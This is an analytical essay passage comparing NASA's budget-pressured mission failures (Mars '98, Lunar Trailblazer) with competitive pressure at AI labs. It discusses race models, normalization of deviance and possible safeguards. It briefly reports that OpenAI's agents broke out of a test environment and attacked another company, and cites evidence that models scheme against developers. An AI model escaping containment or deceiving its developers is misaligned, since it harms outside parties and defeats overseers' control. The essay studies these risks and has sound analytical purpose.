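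The board's report does not mention the losses of 1999, and no other NASA review from 2025 or 2026 appears to have drawn on them. The report's own lessons may also have spread slowly. Moon Monday's *NASA falters in communications yet again with Lunar Trailblazer failure* criticised the agency for how it handled the findings on a taxpayer-funded mission. However, the board spoke for an hour with the team of ESCAPADE, a pair of small Mars orbiters then being prepared for launch, and planned to brief that mission's reviewers.

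### Accepting more risk on cheap missions

NASA is again trying to fly more missions for less money. Jared Isaacman, its administrator, wants ten $100 million science missions in flight and likes the phrase "more shots on goal", according to Nicky Fox, the head of NASA science, in Ars Technica's *I'll buy 10 of those* (2026). The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate* (2026) asked whether this was a second version of the 1990s policy and noted that even NASA's low-cost missions had grown steadily more expensive since 1999.

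There is a good case for returning to cheaper missions, but the record of recent ones is poor. In testimony to the Senate, Isaacman pointed to Mars Sample Return, whose estimated cost rose from as much as $4 billion to more than $10 billion before NASA cancelled it, with $2 billion already spent. A failed $100 million mission would lose far less. However, The Space Review counted one success, two partial failures, one failure and two cancellations in NASA's programme of low-cost commercial Moon landers. Scientific American's *This Mars-Bound Spacecraft Will Test Jared Isaacman’s Vision for NASA* described the programme behind both Trailblazer and ESCAPADE as "largely unsuccessful".

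A complaint in 2000 was that managers had no written guidance on risk. Class D partly fixes this, because everyone on Trailblazer knew that NASA had classed the mission as risky. But JPL, Caltech and Lockheed Martin each understood the class differently. Shortly before launch, Lockheed Martin's leaders considered 11 test failures that engineers had not fully explained. They thought it was risky to fly without full explanations, but accepted the risk because the mission was Class D.

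This repeats the error that the Young team described, but with an official label. Engineers can estimate the risk of flying without a backup radio, but not the risk from a failure they cannot explain. The board's lesson was that "to assess and accept the risk, you must understand the risk". If a project lacks the resources to understand a risk, Melito wanted everyone involved to be told that nobody knew its size. Melito's position is close to the definition of acceptable risk that NASA had adopted in December 2000.

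Even the argument for more shots on goal supports some extra testing. Suppose a $72 million mission has a 60 percent chance of success, and another $3.6 million of testing would add 5 percent to its cost. NASA would get more successes for its money if the testing raised the chance of success by more than:

0.60 × (3.6 ÷ 72) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

These figures are only illustrative, but a test that can catch a spacecraft pointing its panels away from the Sun could plausibly meet that threshold. A cheap mission can reasonably leave out the many tests that would not. Someone still has to work out which tests to keep, and the board found that Trailblazer had enough staff to deal with "known fires" but not to look for unknown ones.

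Also, flying many cheap missions spreads risk only if they fail for different reasons. Lockheed Martin had designed Janus, a pair of small asteroid probes, as the first in the same line of cheap spacecraft as Trailblazer. NASA cancelled Janus and put it in storage, and the Trailblazer board found that Janus had the same mistake in its solar panel definitions. If both missions had flown as designed, that mistake could have threatened all three spacecraft.

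The board suggested that NASA study successful missions with similar budgets and reconsider whether the programme's cost cap was too low. Trailblazer had exceeded its $55 million cap during development, and NASA reviewed whether to end the mission but let it continue. The boards of 2000 would have seen that review as the time to ask whether the remaining money, time and staff were enough for the job. According to the later board, nobody reassessed the mission when its main assumptions changed.

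NASA may now find it harder to give small missions that kind of attention. GAO reported in 2026 that the agency's civil service workforce fell by nearly 22 percent in 2025. That is almost as much as it fell in the six years of cuts before the Mars losses. Of 36 projects, 25 had reported effects from the reduced staffing. In February 2026 Isaacman announced plans to hire again, but the president's budget request for 2027 would cut the agency's funding by more than 20 percent.

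## How far the comparison with AI development holds

Lunar Trailblazer came from the same organisations as Mars '98, so the same weaknesses could easily return. AI labs build a different kind of system for different customers. NASA's experience is a guide to theirs only if four premises are true:

1. Labs are under a similar kind of pressure.
2. The pressure weakens the same work, such as testing and review.
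3. That work would catch the AI failures that matter most.
4. NASA's remedies would work at a lab.

Some lessons hold even if pressure did not cause NASA's losses. For example, engineers should repeat a test spoiled by a wiring fault, whatever reason they might have for skipping it. The claim that competition is making AI less safe depends more on whether pressure caused those losses.

### Pressure from a budget and pressure from rivals

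Mars '98 was short of money because NASA headquarters had capped its budget, and headquarters could have raised the cap. The Stephenson board assumed that more money could be made available when it included "obtain more funds" in its advice to NASA.

Labs are under pressure mainly from one another. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". In *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Axios compared this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

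Money constrains AI labs less than it constrained NASA. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company that can raise that much can hire more testers, but it cannot stop its rivals from moving ahead during testing.

JPL and Lockheed Martin also feared losing business, so the contrast with NASA is not complete. The Boeing 737 MAX is a closer parallel in aerospace, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares it with AI labs. When Airbus announced a more efficient airliner, Boeing modified its existing 737 instead of designing a new one, which was faster and cheaper. Larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor,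 and faulty readings led to two fatal crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019. Pressure from a rival can therefore weaken assurance too, though the evidence for this comes from Boeing rather than Mars '98.

A lab can move a release date, but it has no launch window to force a project to finish, and a lab that has released one model is already working on the next. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) lists "permanent rush cultures" among the conditions that precede disasters. One of its examples is the submarine USS Scorpion, which sank after the US Navy had cut safety work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner.

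### A formal model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivals might cut safety even if none of them wants a disaster. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

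A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

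se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With μ = 1, dropping all precautions gains a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest, and the formulas give these results:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
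| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It is lowest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks to stay ahead.

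There are exceptions. With enmity of 0.5, the table shows less risk when the teams know everything than when each knows only its own capability. More teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. For example, going from two teams to five with μ = 4 and enmity of 0.5 lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because all five are unlikely to be weak at once.

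### What the model leaves out

These percentages come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. In the model, teams choose their safety level once, only the winner's choice matters, and each unit of added safety slows a team by the same amount. Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that every team had the same level of enmity towards the others, and suggested that a refined model could vary that level and let the race unfold over time.

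In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled a race over time between two firms. Each can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may either race or hold back, and when it is high, racing by both is no longer an equilibrium. Purely selfish firms can therefore slow down without government intervention if they expect a disaster to hurt them enough.

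In the newer model, restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, by contrast, knowing a rival's capability encourages a team to gamble, but the teams never react to one another. Labs react to one another over many releases, so the newer model is probably the better guide to whether outside assessors should report on unreleased AI models.

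In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They chose the unsafe option more readily when they were behind, but the data did not support the predicted effect of the level of risk. This is a reason to doubt that greater danger alone will make labs slow down, although people playing a game have much less to lose than a company.

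### Whether pressure weakens the same work

Barkett and colleagues base their argument on the "normalization of deviance", a term from sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger accident. It means that people gradually accept an unsafe practice because nothing bad has happened yet. Before Challenger's last flight, engineers had recorded damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Eventually the engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

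A clean record was misleading on Mars '98 too. The Stephenson board told NASA that the Climate Orbiter mission had been considered extremely successful until just before the spacecraft reached Mars. Releasing models without a serious incident may similarly reassure a lab, even though its next model can do more.

According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' computers. If the report is right, those warnings closely parallel the ones that nobody pursued on Climate Orbiter.

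But labs have also added checks under the same pressure. OpenAI accepted monitoring that uses a lot of computing power, and Anthropic gave METR wide access to its staff and systems. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that people in AI safety are much more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. They also accept that rewritten safety policies and the departures of safety researchers could mean either that a lab is learning or that it is lowering its standards.

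They suggest checking what each policy change follows. Revisions after new safety findings would suggest that a lab is learning, while loosening after competitors' moves would suggest that its standards are slipping. OpenAI strengthened its controls after the attack on Hugging Face, which looks like learning. OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals and Anthropic's removal of its stopping rule fit slipping standards better. These are only three changes, and competitors release models so often that almost any revision will follow a release.

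Pressure may also affect some checks more than others. Customers quickly notice a model that makes up facts or ignores instructions, so a lab has a commercial reason to test for these faults. Customers are much less likely to notice that a lab shortened a test of whether the model helps with biological weapons.

### Which failures the checks could catch

Spacecraft engineers can often turn a danger into a precise requirement. For Polar Lander, they could have written that a brief signal from a leg while the lander was above 40 metres must not stop the engines, and tested for it. "The model must behave well" lacks this precision, because evaluators have to decide what good behaviour means in each situation.

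A measurable goal can still be the wrong one. Kroll and colleagues describe software that helped decide which American patients needed extra care. It used past spending as a measure of illness, but less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so it underestimated Black patients' needs. Although the developers had worried about bias, testing how accurately the software predicted spending could not have revealed the mistake.

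Barkett and colleagues add that engineers can inspect a rubber seal and measure its damage, but it is often unclear whether odd behaviour in an AI model is a fault. Kroll and colleagues are less willing to treat AI as a special case, because operating systems and databases have long surprised their designers too. They argue that developers have abandoned the established practice of writing down what software must do because they believe AI is new.

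Who is right depends on the kind of failure. The requirement "A model in training must not reach the internet" is as testable as any of Polar Lander's requirements, and OpenAI's incident in September 2026 was a failure of that kind. Nobody has an equally clear test for whether a model would deceive its developers if it had a good opportunity. NASA's lessons therefore apply more directly to the systems that contain, monitor and shut down a model than to the model's own tendencies.

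Labs also have more chances to correct a mistake. A lab can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, whereas NASA could not repair a lander after it crashed. Controllers can sometimes repair a spacecraft's software from Earth, though, as they did with Spirit, and in both fields someone has to notice a fault before anyone can fix it. A lab loses this control once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can keep a copy. Even when a lab can withdraw a model, doing so does not recover data the model has already helped someone steal.

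### When the harm falls on other people

NASA, its scientists and American taxpayers bore the 1999 losses, but when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, they attacked a different company.

This changes how much testing a lab has reason to pay for. Suppose a test costs $1 million and removes a 1 percent chance of $500 million in damage. The test is worth doing because it prevents $5 million in damage on average. But if the lab would bear only a tenth of the damage, the test saves the lab only $500,000 on average, and a lab that considers only its own costs will skip the test.

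*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this shared danger as a separate reason to race, alongside impatience and the contest to be first. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms in their model would find it easier to hold back if they also cared about losses to society.

The argument that faster, better, cheaper was good value does not apply easily to AI. NASA could reasonably accept some failed missions in return for more science, because it received the science and bore most of the losses. A lab that accepts more failures may keep the profits while other people, who never agreed to the risk, bear part of the harm.

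### Safety culture and high-reliability organisations

NASA's boards wanted people to behave differently as well as follow new procedures. Researchers have studied a similar goal in "high-reliability organisations", such as air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants, which run dangerous systems with few serious accidents. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends that AI researchers adopt some of these organisations' habits, including a "preoccupation with failure" and a reluctance to simplify.

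According to Kroll and colleagues, these organisations treat small irregularities as problems to investigate, make clear who is accountable for each decision, and use failures to learn how to improve the system instead of mainly looking for someone to blame. The thruster data that puzzled Climate Orbiter's navigators would have been such an irregularity.

Little is known about how far labs have adopted these habits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks, and eight received 10 percent or less for risk culture. But a company's framework may leave out good habits it has, or describe habits it lacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors examine whether a company actively looks for hidden weaknesses, not only whether it has safety policies. Assessors who work inside a lab can judge this better than people who only read its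 frameworks.

Managers cannot change a culture just by ordering it. Kroll and colleagues cite the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers often treat culture as something they can install, like an operating system. They also point to experiments in which an official devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the team saw the criticism as a formality. Critics need independence, access to information, protection and some influence over the decision. It helps most when the organisation agrees in advance which concerns will stop the work, so that nobody has to win the same argument each time.

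Barkett and colleagues recommend several of the same remedies as NASA's boards, including answering objections in writing and having safety staff report to someone other than the managers in charge of a release. They would also require evidence that a model is safe before each expansion of its use, so that people who want to wait don't have to prove it is dangerous. Two of their proposals come from aviation: an independent body to investigate accidents, like the US National Transportation Safety Board, and a system for reporting mistakes anonymously and without punishment.

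### Choosing an analogy to fit the conclusion

Someone who already believes that labs are reckless can easily find a past disaster to compare them to. Barkett and colleagues say that they chose their three cases because the records were detailed, and that the cases show how standards slip but not how often this ends in disaster. Organisations that let standards slip in the same way but had no accident are rarely investigated thoroughly.

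The same disasters can support different conclusions. Kroll and colleagues also use Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, but they reject questions about risk "from AI" itself and think speculation about future systems distracts from harm in real ones. Barkett and colleagues cite evidence that advanced models scheme against their developers, and consider this an important part of the danger. Past accidents cannot settle this disagreement, because none involved a machine that might deceive its operators.

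Faster, better, cheaper can be used selectively in the same way. A writer who starts from Mars '98 will tell labs to slow down and test more, while one who starts from Pathfinder, or from the policy's scientific results per dollar, could tell them to release often and learn from failures.

The two groups of researchers agree more about remedies than about risks. Both want people who object to be protected and hard for decision-makers to ignore. This agreement gives the analogy with NASA some support, though less than it would if both groups didn't draw on Vaughan's work and many of the same accidents. Comparing labs directly would be a better test. If the analogy is sound, labs that shorten their tests or overload their reviewers should miss more faults that their existing methods could have found.

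### What one lab can do alone

A lab can adopt a safeguard by itself if the safeguard takes little time or improves its product. If the safeguard would cause a long delay, reveal the lab's progress or give outsiders power over its decisions, the lab is more likely to need its rivals to adopt it too, or a law to require it.

| Safeguard | What one lab could do alone | What would need rivals or law |
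|---|---|---|
| Margin | Reserve some days and computing power for late tests | A long waiting period before every release |
| Realistic testing | Test the final model with its real tools and safeguards | Common methods that allow fair comparisons between labs |
| Warning signs | Record and investigate odd behaviour inside the company | Prompt warnings to other labs |
| Independent review | Invite assessors and give them wide access | Assessors whom the lab cannot choose or dismiss |
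| Staffing | Hire more safety staff and limit their hours | Very little, except training more specialists |
| Readiness decision | Pause for days or weeks | Pause for many months |

One lab can commit to independent review before others do. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic had promised permanent access. The promise came two months before OpenAI's agreements. But a lab can withdraw what it gives voluntarily, so a law would offer more lasting protection.

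Sharing warnings is harder for a lab to do alone, because a warning can reveal how far its research has advanced. In the mathematical model in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), a lab that reports a dangerous ability helps others defend against it, but may also prompt a rival to invest sooner. More advanced labs therefore withhold reports more often. Paying labs to report produces more warnings, but also makes each warning more likely to speed up a rival. Adding a confidential channel can greatly reduce this effect, which supports letting labs send some reports to a restricted group before publishing them.

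A long pause is the hardest safeguard for a lab to adopt alone. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea within hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already said he hoped for voluntary slowdowns until labs share a safety standard, in a statement quoted by Sloan (2026) in *Pacing consensus*.

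Rivals who agree to slow down may break competition law. Nine days after Amodei's essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. Lawyers and economists disagree about whether safety agreements need special protection, a question debated in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

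A slowdown could also protect whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and doubted that the industry should police itself. Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends largely on who has to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of restraint, the leader gives up part of its advantage by pausing while the firm behind catches up. A rule that froze every lab in its current position would preserve that advantage.

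The US government has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu, but it is not legally binding.

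A law with the same rules for every lab would largely avoid the competition problem, because the companies would not have to agree among themselves. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for such a law and listed steps Anthropic had already taken towards them. But an American law would not bind labs in China. Amodei had acknowledged in September that democracies could safely slow down only by as much as their companies were ahead, so even a national rule might allow less delay than a dangerous model required.
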